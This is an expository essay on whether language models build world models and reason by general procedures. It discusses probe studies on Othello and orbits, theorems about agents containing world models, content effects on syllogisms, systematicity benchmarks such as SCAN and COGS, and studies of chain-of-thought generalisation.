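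Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe both of those analyses in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and introduce a test that does not require examining the network's internals. They reason that how a learner generalises from very little data reveals its assumptions. If a network has learned the state of the board and relies on it, it should easily learn a new task that depends only on the board, and its guesses should be consistent with the state of the board. They call the test an inductive-bias probe, after the technical term for a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

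MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the simplest version with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay" at each step, and a network learns to predict the next call. If the frog starts on the first pad, both "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" leave it on the second. The test then goes as follows:

1. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1.
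2. They train the network a little further on a few sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. They ask for labels on new sequences.
4. They repeat this with many random labellings and score the pattern of answers.

One score measures how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end on the same pad, and the other measures how well it separates sequences that end on different pads. A score of 1 is perfect on either measure, and 0 means the network does no better than an uninformative one.

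Networks did fairly well with two or three pads. With five, prior training on the calls raised a transformer's first score from 0.27 to 0.48 but lowered its second from 0.74 to 0.68. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, learning to predict moves gave a transformer no advantage on new tasks about the board. After training on 20 million games, it scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for the same design with no training on games.

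Vafa and colleagues found that the networks had instead learned enough of the board to predict the next move. When they trained one to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks also tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

The argument from prediction holds only for hidden facts that affect the text. A disc that doesn't affect the next move may matter ten moves later, but a transformer can reread the full list of moves then, so it doesn't need to track the board in between. Likewise, a model could learn enough about Sally to predict where she will look without learning anything that would also let it predict what she will say to Anne.

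The most striking experiment concerned planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written out as a list of positions over time. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well. Isaac Newton went further and explained them by a force

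$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. His law also covers cannonballs and tides.

To see whether the transformer had taken the same step, the researchers trained it further on a small sample of true forces and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then used software that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The software returned five different formulas for the transformer's forces in five samples of solar systems. All were nonsensical, and three left out distance. In one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

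The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, which sees only positions, while the comparison system was given the planet's mass. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network has little information from which to infer it. But this disadvantage cannot explain why the formulas ignored distance, which the network could work out from the positions. The result is good evidence that a model can predict very accurately without learning the laws behind the data.

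The orbit study is weaker evidence about large language models. Its transformer was trained only on orbits, all of which could be continued without any notion of force. Language models train on text in which people also explain, argue and ask about the same events from many angles, which puts more pressure on a network to learn something that works for all of them. In MIT's article, Vafa said his team had asked only whether such networks have moved from predictions to world models so far, not whether they could.

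### Must a capable agent have a model of its world?

In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about what must be true of any agent that reaches a wide enough range of goals. Their proof does not rely on inspecting a particular network.

The theorem applies to an agent in a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses among at least two actions, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. The agent can reach every state from every other, and it can see which state it is in. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be competent at every such goal, meaning that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it learned.

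For any such agent with $n$ greater than 1, an observer who sees only its choices can work out how the world behaves. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with $\delta$ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.24 of the true probability if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and within 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

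In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent can either pull a red lever and then aim for at most three openings in ten presses, or pull a blue lever and aim for more than three. Its choice of lever shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The observer repeats the offer with a threshold of four openings, then five, and so on. The observer can work out the probability that a press opens the door from the threshold at which the agent switches levers, so the agent's behaviour must already contain that information.

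Richens and colleagues also proved a result that limits the first. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can perform perfectly even if the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. An agent has to learn how its world works only if it pursues goals that take several steps.

The theorem's conditions are a poor fit for a language model answering a question about Sally. The model isn't acting over many steps to reach a goal in Sally's world, and it cannot observe that world's full state, since her belief is hidden. Nor has anyone shown that it is competent at every goal in a large set. If we treat the conversation as the world and each new token as an action, the world's only rule is that each token is added to the end of the text, so the theorem would guarantee only a model of that rule, not a model of Sally's marble.

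Some of these conditions may matter less than others. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Some agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the competence condition, but the researchers could still recover a good model of the world from the agents' choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent sees only in part. Language models that carry out long programming tasks or search for mathematical proofs also resemble the theorem's agents more than a model that answers one question about a story does. But even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information about the world, and the agent might not use that information to plan.

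An earlier theorem, proved by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt in 2024, is closer to the dispute about altered stories. It shows that an agent must have learned a causal model if it copes with a large enough range of changes in its environment. Coping with such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two things always change together, an agent can reach its goals without knowing which causes which, but it will go wrong when something interferes with one of them. Sally's window is a change of this kind. To apply the theorem to a language model, however, one would first have to show that the model copes with a wide range of such changes, which is what the two sides dispute.

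## The case that models do both

A third view is that a language model contains both general procedures and associations tied to particular content, and that which of them determines the answer varies from case to case. This would explain how the same model can track Sally's belief in one story and fail to track it in a nearly identical one. Most of the evidence comes from logic problems, because researchers can easily write problems in which the conclusion that follows from the premises contradicts common knowledge.

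### Content-specific and content-general computation

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a step of computation content-specific if it is reliable only because of what it is about. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". This is a good continuation, but learning it doesn't help the model continue any other phrase. Modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", works equally well whether P and Q are about rain and wet streets or a passport and a locked drawer. Shea calls such steps content-general in the later *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*.

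Shea's test is whether we can infer from the right way to treat one input how to treat others. We can't infer from the fact that dogs bark whether parrots fly. But a system that infers that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal should also infer that Oleg the meerkat is skittish if all meerkats are skittish.

According to Shea, people do both, and with the same concepts. Someone who hears that Fido is a dog may think straight away that Fido barks, or may infer it from a premise about all dogs. Associations take a lot of training but then give quick answers. General procedures can handle cases nobody has met before, but they take more work, partly because the thinker has to find the relevant premises among everything she knows.

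This distinction is independent of the one between pattern completion and structured simulation. The first-location rule applies equally to marbles, passports and cats, but it still gives the wrong answer in the case of Sally's window. A belief tracker needs some specific knowledge, such as that people can see through glass. So even a model with a good general procedure for tracking beliefs would depend on associations to apply it.

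### When belief and logic conflict

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises themselves can be false. People often confuse validity with whether the conclusion is believable, which psychologists call a content effect. To measure it, researchers use valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The examples below about dolphins and roses come from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026).

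| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All dogs are mammals. Poodles are dogs. So poodles are mammals. | All things with fins live in the desert. Dolphins have fins. So dolphins live in the desert. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All flowers need water. Cats need water. So cats are flowers. |

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to language models, and in 2023 they also gave them to several hundred people. The models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, which are arguments from two premises like those in the table, people and all five models did better when belief and logic agreed. The largest effect was that they accepted believable conclusions whether or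 not these followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, logic had more influence on the answers of people and most of the models.

The researchers also replaced the familiar words with nonsense words, so a model could not judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable. The PaLM models could still tell valid from invalid arguments fairly well, whereas GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to label all of them valid. Success on nonsense arguments is better evidence of a general procedure than a high score on familiar content, and in 2023 only some of the models succeeded.

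Content mattered less on an easier task. When told that puddles are bigger than seas, people and models usually concluded correctly that seas are smaller than puddles, and the absurd premise did not significantly affect their accuracy.

The hardest task was the Wason card task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must decide which ones they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, although the logic is the same.

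In Lampinen and colleagues' version, people and models had to pick exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15% did significantly better, but only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five models this advantage was only marginally significant.

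Newer models show the same effect on syllogisms when they answer immediately, but it can nearly disappear when they write out their reasoning. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) scores the effect from 0, where believability makes no difference, to 1, where it determines every answer. Qwen3-14B, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 0.213 without written steps and 0.014 with them. Its accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions rose from 61% to 93%. Maraia and colleagues found that writing out steps gave little benefit to Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, whose score for accuracy and freedom from bias rose only from about 30 to 34 out of 100.

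### A syllogism circuit inside GPT-2

These results fit a model with two competing methods for reaching an answer, but they don't show that it has two. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the general method inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with various letters, and checked whether it gave C a higher probability than B. It did so 67% of the time.

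To find the parts responsible, they used activation patching, which means copying an internal signal from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. They replaced the second B with an unrelated letter, so that C no longer followed, and then restored signals from the original run one at a time. These and similar experiments pointed to a circuit, a small set of parts that work together:

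1. Some attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, favour B because it came after "A are" in the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A further head uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where the model gives its answer.

On syllogisms written with letters, the circuit alone performed as well as the whole model, and removing it made the model worse. The same happened when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or "all" with "each". The circuit therefore generalizes across content, but it isn't a reliable way to reason logically. A rule of dropping the repeated term would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues also tested all 15 unconditionally valid forms of syllogism, and the model reached 60% accuracy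 on only four.

They then replaced the letters with words. Some of the premises were true, as in an argument that all men are mortal, and some were false, as in an argument that all pilots are blond because all people are blond. Removing the circuit hurt performance on both, so the model still relied on it. But the circuit alone matched the whole model only when the premises were true. Kim and colleagues conclude that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, "contaminate" the general mechanism. Millière and Buckner describe the circuit as overridden.

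"Overridden" is a little too strong for this result. With the other heads switched off, the circuit did worse than the full model, so the model must also have been getting something useful from outside the circuit. The effect of false premises varied across other models, too. Accuracy fell from 81% with true premises to 70% with false ones in Llama 3.2 1B, but rose from 31% to 43% in Pythia-1B.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that content interferes. The choice between "people" and "blond" shouldn't depend on whether the argument is about pilots or some other group. When Kim and colleagues changed the subject of an argument written with letters, the model's preference for the right answer stayed the same on average. When they changed the subject of an argument written with words, the odds of the right answer over the wrong one fell by about half on average, though the change varied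 widely.

### What follows from people making the same errors

A common reply to reports of such errors is that people make them too (they also get some altered false-belief stories wrong), and nobody concludes that people can't reason. This is a good reply to a sceptic who treats any content effect as proof that a model has no general procedure, since by that standard people would have none either. But we may still learn something from the errors.

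We excuse people's reasoning errors because we have other evidence that they can reason. Someone who accepts the argument about roses can often see the mistake once a friend points out that cats need water too, and can then spot the same flaw in a different argument. We should excuse a model's errors too if there is similar evidence that it can reason, such as good performance on arguments with nonsense words. In 2023, there was some evidence of this kind for PaLM 2 and much less for Chinchilla, though both made the errors that people make.

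Shared errors also don't establish that models and people reason by the same mechanism. Language models learn from text written by people with these biases, and might copy the errors without the process that produced them. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility and another, that similar experience could give people and models the same bias even if they work quite differently inside. Most of what both encounter is believable, so relying on believability helps people draw the right conclusions and helps models predict text.

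Shared errors are better evidence of a shared mechanism when they match in details that copying or similar experience would be unlikely to produce. The results here are mixed. Among syllogisms with the same combination of validity and believability, models tended to get the same ones wrong as people did. Models were also less confident on syllogisms that took people longer. On the card task, however, the errors differed. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, D and 3 in the example above. Models did this less often and chose a card like F more often. That suggests a different process, although the models' errors were closer to people's in some cases when the researchers scored the answers in another way.

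Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model on text with the human reasoning errors removed. If the content effect still appeared, copying could not be its only source.

### What a mixed account has to predict

A mixed account can seem to fit any result. If the model is right, the general procedure won, and if it is wrong, an association did. To avoid this, its defenders have to estimate the strength of each before the test. In the simplest version, the two add up:

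$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=g+c\,s$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $g$ is the strength of the general procedure, and $c$ is the influence of the content. The value of $s$ is 1 when belief supports the logic, −1 when belief conflicts with it, and 0 for nonsense words.

Bertolazzi and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct illustrate how this could work. Without written steps, the model was right about 99% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 64% when they conflicted, which gives $g$ ≈ 2.6 and $c$ ≈ 2.0. The formula then predicts about 93% accuracy with nonsense words. A model that used only associations should score close to 50%, and one that used only a general procedure should not have shown a gap between the first two conditions. The prediction is rough, because the model was almost perfect when belief and logic agreed and because the nonsense words may themselves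 make the task harder. But a score of 60% would be strong evidence against this version of the account.

Content should also influence a model more where the model's prior belief is stronger. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports something similar for written-out reasoning, where models with a strong initial belief wrote shorter explanations and gave fewer reasons against the other options.

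Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the prediction that a model will confuse validity with believability if it represents the two in similar ways. In each of ten models, they compared the average internal activity when the model judged arguments valid with the average when it judged them invalid. The difference gives a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a second direction in the same way, using statements that the model judged true or false. The more closely the two directions matched, the larger the content effect tended to be. Adding the true–false direction to a model's activity could also flip its judgement of whether an argument was valid.

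The researchers then tried to separate the two. Pushing Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's activity away from its usual state when judging truth reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy stayed at about 82%. This fits a mixed account, because they weakened one influence and the model could still use the other. Written-out reasoning also nearly removed the content effect, but the two directions remained just as similar. That finding fits less neatly, because it means similarity alone can't explain when content determines the answer.

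Other successful corrections are harder to interpret. Maraia and colleagues trained small add-on networks to move a model's activity towards what it would be if letters replaced the words in the argument. This raised Mistral-7B's combined score from about 30 to 96. But the training used the correct labels for valid and invalid arguments, so the add-ons may have learned to recognise validity themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B further on arguments that used placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96% accuracy with a small content effect. This shows that training can teach a model to ignore content, but not that the model could already do so beforehand.

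Researchers can use linguistics puzzles to test the general procedure without retraining the model. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the spelling in linguistics olympiad problems so that knowing the language would help less, but kept the steps to the solution the same. They concluded that models had been using shortcuts on the original problems.

The same method could work for stories about beliefs. Suppose Sally leaves some milk in a wardrobe, and Anne moves it to the fridge while Sally is away. Sally will look in the wardrobe, but a model may be biased towards answering "the fridge" because milk is usually kept there. A story in which a marble moves from a basket to a box doesn't create this bias. A mixed account therefore predicts more errors with the milk, by an amount that depends on how strongly the model expects to find milk in a fridge when there is no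 story. If the researchers then replaced "milk", "wardrobe" and "fridge" with invented words, the extra errors should disappear.

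## Whether learned rules carry over to new combinations

Anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) they used it to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Today's tests of systematic generalisation stem from that argument.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. Their explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one can form the other. The basic design of a neural network doesn't require this link. A network could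 have one pattern of activity for "Jerry loves Paul" and an unrelated one for "Paul loves Jerry", and learn to handle only one of them.

*Systematicity redux*, a later philosophy paper, presents the argument as a dilemma. If neural networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a system of structured symbols, they are only a way to build such a system, not an alternative to it.

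The structured simulation view is compatible with a language model implementing a symbol system, since that would be one way of simulating. It would count against the view if the model could handle one combination but not another made of the same parts, for instance if it could track Sally's belief when Anne moves the marble but not Anne's belief when Sally moves it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that a network's good behaviour alone would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. If a language had only four sentences, a list of all four would cover it but would not explain why every speaker knows all four. Most experiments since the original argument have addressed the easier question of whether networks behave systematically at all.

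### SCAN and the word "jump"

Even the easier question is hard to answer about a large language model. If it handles "Paul loves Jerry" correctly, it may have learned a rule, or its training data may have included thousands of similar sentences. Researchers therefore train a network from scratch on a small artificial data set that leaves out the combinations they plan to test, so those combinations are sure to be new to the network.

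In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether networks can apply learned rules to new combinations. They used SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that use only 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, a jump and three steps. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and varied which commands they left out of training.

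| Commands left out of training | Best average accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All commands that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the tests with "turn left" and "jump", the networks learned what each command meant on its own. They did much better with "turn left" because they had also seen left turns in many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas they had seen a jump only by itself. Lake and Baroni measured how similarly one of the networks represented different commands, on a scale where 1 means the same direction in its internal space. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but no command scored above 0.15 with "jump". This fits the interpolation account well. "Jump" had no close neighbours, so what the network had learned about "walk" and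 "run" did not carry over to it.

The test is a little harsh, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does. When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump", accuracy rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but gradually, and not as if they had found a rule. Even a network that did well with "turn left" got "jump right and turn left twice" right and "jump right and turn left" wrong. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so high scores on it also need careful interpretation.

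### New words and new sentence structures

SCAN covers only a tiny part of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a broader test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas that express their meaning. Kim and Linzen trained small transformers and recurrent networks on about 24,000 sentences. The networks were right 96–99% of the time on new sentences of the same kinds, but their average accuracy was only 16–35% on sentences with combinations withheld from training. Accuracy on these withheld combinations also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

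Some of the withheld combinations put a known word into a known structure where it had not appeared before. In training, "hedgehog" was only ever the subject of a sentence, and the network then had to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog." Other combinations required a new structure. Phrases such as "on the plate" described only the object of a sentence in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but in the test they could also describe the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned." The test also included clauses nested more deeply than those in the training data. Accuracy on all the new structures was zero or close to it.

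Later models closed only part of this gap. After training on COGS, T5, a language model Google released in 2019, scored 97% on new uses of known words but 0%, 0% and 9% on the three types of new structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the task with known structures as learning to fill in fixed templates. The same distinction applies to belief stories. A story about Priya's passport puts new words into the Sally-Anne template, whereas letting Sally watch through a window changes how the parts of the story relate to each other.

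The notation was partly responsible for the zeros on new structures, which had looked like a fundamental limit. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) noticed in *ReCOGS* that COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula character by character. In these formulas, each thing's name comes from its position in the sentence, so a cat is "x_1" in "A cat rolled Lina" and "x_3" in "Lina rolled a cat". These names have nothing to do with meaning, and longer sentences need names that the network has rarely or never written.

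Wu and colleagues first removed the redundant "x_" and kept the number. This raised a small transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% at using names as objects when it had seen those names only on their own. It helped little with new structures, but other meaning-preserving changes, including longer training examples, let even simple models make progress on them. A notation can also make a test too easy. Models had scored much better on a version of COGS without variables, but Wu and colleagues showed that it turns "A zebra needs to walk" into "A zebra needs a zebra to walk", where the two zebras may be different animals.

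Kim and Linzen had anticipated the problem with names. Only 0.5% of the errors on deeply nested sentences had the right structure with wrong numbers, while in 90% the network ended its output too early. Notation could still have contributed to those early stops, since a network that has never had to write such long formulas may stop before it reaches the unfamiliar numbers. Wu and colleagues' revised test was still very hard for 2023 models. Notation therefore explains some of the failures on new structures, but probably not all.

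### Training a network to learn new rules

A network trained once on a fixed set of commands never has to work out the meaning of a new word from a few examples. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a network practice at exactly this. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality, where meta-learning means learning how to learn. It works as follows:

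1. A program invents a small language. Four nonsense words each stand for a coloured circle, and three others are instructions, such as repeating a circle three times.
2. The network receives up to 14 example phrases with their meanings, together with a new phrase. If "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "dax fep" is red three times, then "wif fep" should be green three times.
3. The training algorithm compares the network's answer with the target and adjusts the weights.
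4. The program moves on to another language with different rules and meanings, for 100,000 languages in all.

The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to infer a new language from the examples in its input.

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who had no such practice. People gave the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had mixed these kinds of mistake into the training targets at about the rate people made them, which makes the resemblance less impressive.

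The method also reduced a transformer's error rate on the "jump" commands to 0.2%, from 99.3% with ordinary training. On known structures in COGS, the error rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9%. But the network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and on the new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the network can handle a new language only if it resembles those the network practised on.

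Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found this resemblance was very close. Of the 200 validation languages, 179 had a combination of instructions that had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word or colour played which part. The network could therefore have memorised the combinations and learned only to fill in the words. They also found a language in which the network confused an instruction meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times" and got only 41% of the answers right. But they do not seem to have used the version trained without human mistakes, so the network may have learned to make some of these errors.

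Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples from Lake and Baroni's human experiment and wrote 100 new phrases. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 wrong under every assignment. On one phrase, its accuracy ranged from 62% when green was the colour that appeared only on its own in the examples to 16% when yellow was, although the choice of colour should make no difference.

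The most revealing failure was with repetition. The instructions used in training had produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn an instruction to repeat a circle nine times, or even one to leave it as a single circle. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any instruction to repeat something four times, these couldn't reliably learn that either, although their training had included three and five repetitions. The failure at nine might come from trouble with length, but the failure at four suggests that the networks learned each number of repetitions separately. Nobody has tested people on these variations, though Goodale and Mascarenhas reasonably doubt that people would fail them.

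The results still count against the claim that an ordinary network can't learn to combine familiar parts. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides separate evidence from a task with colours and animals, where meta-learning let a network handle combinations that were missing from its examples. These experiments don't show how far this ability extends beyond the cases a network has practised.

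### The "mirage" study

The written steps of reasoning models, usually called a "chain of thought", might help with new combinations because the model can handle one part at a time. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using networks they trained from scratch to write out such steps.

Zhao and colleagues trained networks to transform short strings of letters. One operation shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, which can be the same one twice, and the network writes the string after each. The networks were right 100% of the time on combinations from the training data. When the researchers trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested the fourth, moving the first letter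 to the end twice, only 0.01% of the answers were right, even though the network had written the intermediate step correctly.

When networks that had learned only "shift, then move" had to move first and then shift, all their answers were right but all their intermediate steps were wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN), so a network that kept shifting first would still get the right answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

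The experiment shows that a network can write convincing steps without following the instructions, but little in the training data required it to follow them. If every problem says "shift, then move", a network can get every answer right without using the instruction. Even with three combinations, the only operation that came after moving the first letter was a shift, so the network could solve those problems without using the second instruction. People would do better because they have already learned elsewhere that instructions matter.

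Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new cases:

$$R_{\text{test}}\le \hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ the average error on the $n$ training examples, $B$ the largest possible error on one example, and $\Delta$ the distance between the training and test cases, from 0 to 1. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It gives only an upper bound on the test error, so a large $\Delta$ doesn't imply that a model must fail. If every test combination is new, the training and test cases don't overlap, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least $2B$. The bound is then uninformative, because the error can never exceed $B$. $\Delta$ also treats all new texts as equally far from the training data. The stories about Sally's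 window and Priya's passport would both be at distance 1 from training data that contained neither, though Priya's should be much easier.

It is less clear whether the results apply to large models. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't seem to help. They also trained two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter problems and saw similar drops on new cases, which makes it less likely that the finding is limited to tiny networks.

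However, a larger network trained on the same few combinations is under no more pressure to learn a general rule than a small one. The variety of the training data probably matters more. With "jump", a change in training cut a transformer's error from 99% to 0.2% without changing its design, and the training data of large language models covers far more kinds of problem than that of any of these networks. The experiments that gave LLaMA and Qwen further training measured how far a habit learned from narrow examples spreads, not whether the models can combine rules that someone explains to them. When researchers explained the rules of invented languages to models in 2026, several adjusted their answers accordingly, though not always successfully.

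Zhao and colleagues also found that a network could handle unseen combinations once they were added to the training data, at a proportion of only about 0.015%. They take this as further evidence that the network depends on having seen similar patterns. It could equally mean that the network had already learned the operations and needed only a few examples to learn that it could combine them freely. Training from scratch shows what a network can fail to learn from a given set of examples, but it doesn't show what a large model has learned from a different and much larger set.

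### New puzzles and new proofs in 2026

Large models also need tests that are new to them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The test consists of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to act to discover the rules and the goal. People could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The 100% score is the better measure of what the model can do if the adaptation only removed obstacles in how Astra received the puzzles and made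 its moves, but the standard score is more informative if the surrounding software handled part of the task, such as keeping track of earlier moves.

Both scores are far higher than those from March and are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't work out unfamiliar rules. They are weaker evidence about completely different kinds of puzzles, because developers had eight months to prepare their models for this type of test, and Lake and Baroni's network shows how much practice on similar tasks can help.

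The mathematical results of late 2026 are stronger evidence that models can go beyond known text, because there were no earlier proofs to imitate. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, also covers the generalization to Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who was not involved, used his own computer checks to confirm both results and a shorter version of 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

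On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which transform the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind must map some smaller part of the space into itself, other than the part that contains only zero. The paper constructs one that doesn't, so the answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

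The models surely recombined techniques from existing mathematics, as mathematicians do. Systematic generalisation requires this ability to combine known techniques correctly in a new argument. These results refute the claim that language models can produce only close variations on their training text.

These results show less about how reliable a model's single, unchecked answer is. Suppose a model finds a valid next step in 30% of its attempts. With ten independent attempts and a checker to identify the valid ones, it will find at least one valid step about 97% of the time. Without the checker, it can't tell which attempts are valid, and a single answer is still right only 30% of the time. Models usually answer questions about where Sally will look without a checker.

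The same difference affects training, because a proof checker lets developers reward proofs even of statements nobody has proved before. For belief stories, developers can reward correct answers only when they already know the answer, and the stories they write for this purpose may all follow a few templates.

Social situations also require the solver to supply more unstated facts than proofs do. A formal proof starts from stated definitions and axioms, and a checker will reject any step that relies on something else. A story about Sally leaves most of the relevant facts unstated, such as that she remembers where she put the marble, or that Anne has no reason to warn her. A model could combine every rule correctly and still wrongly predict that Sally will look in the basket because it failed to account for what she could see from the window.

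## Why small changes to false-belief stories cause errors

### Ullman's alterations

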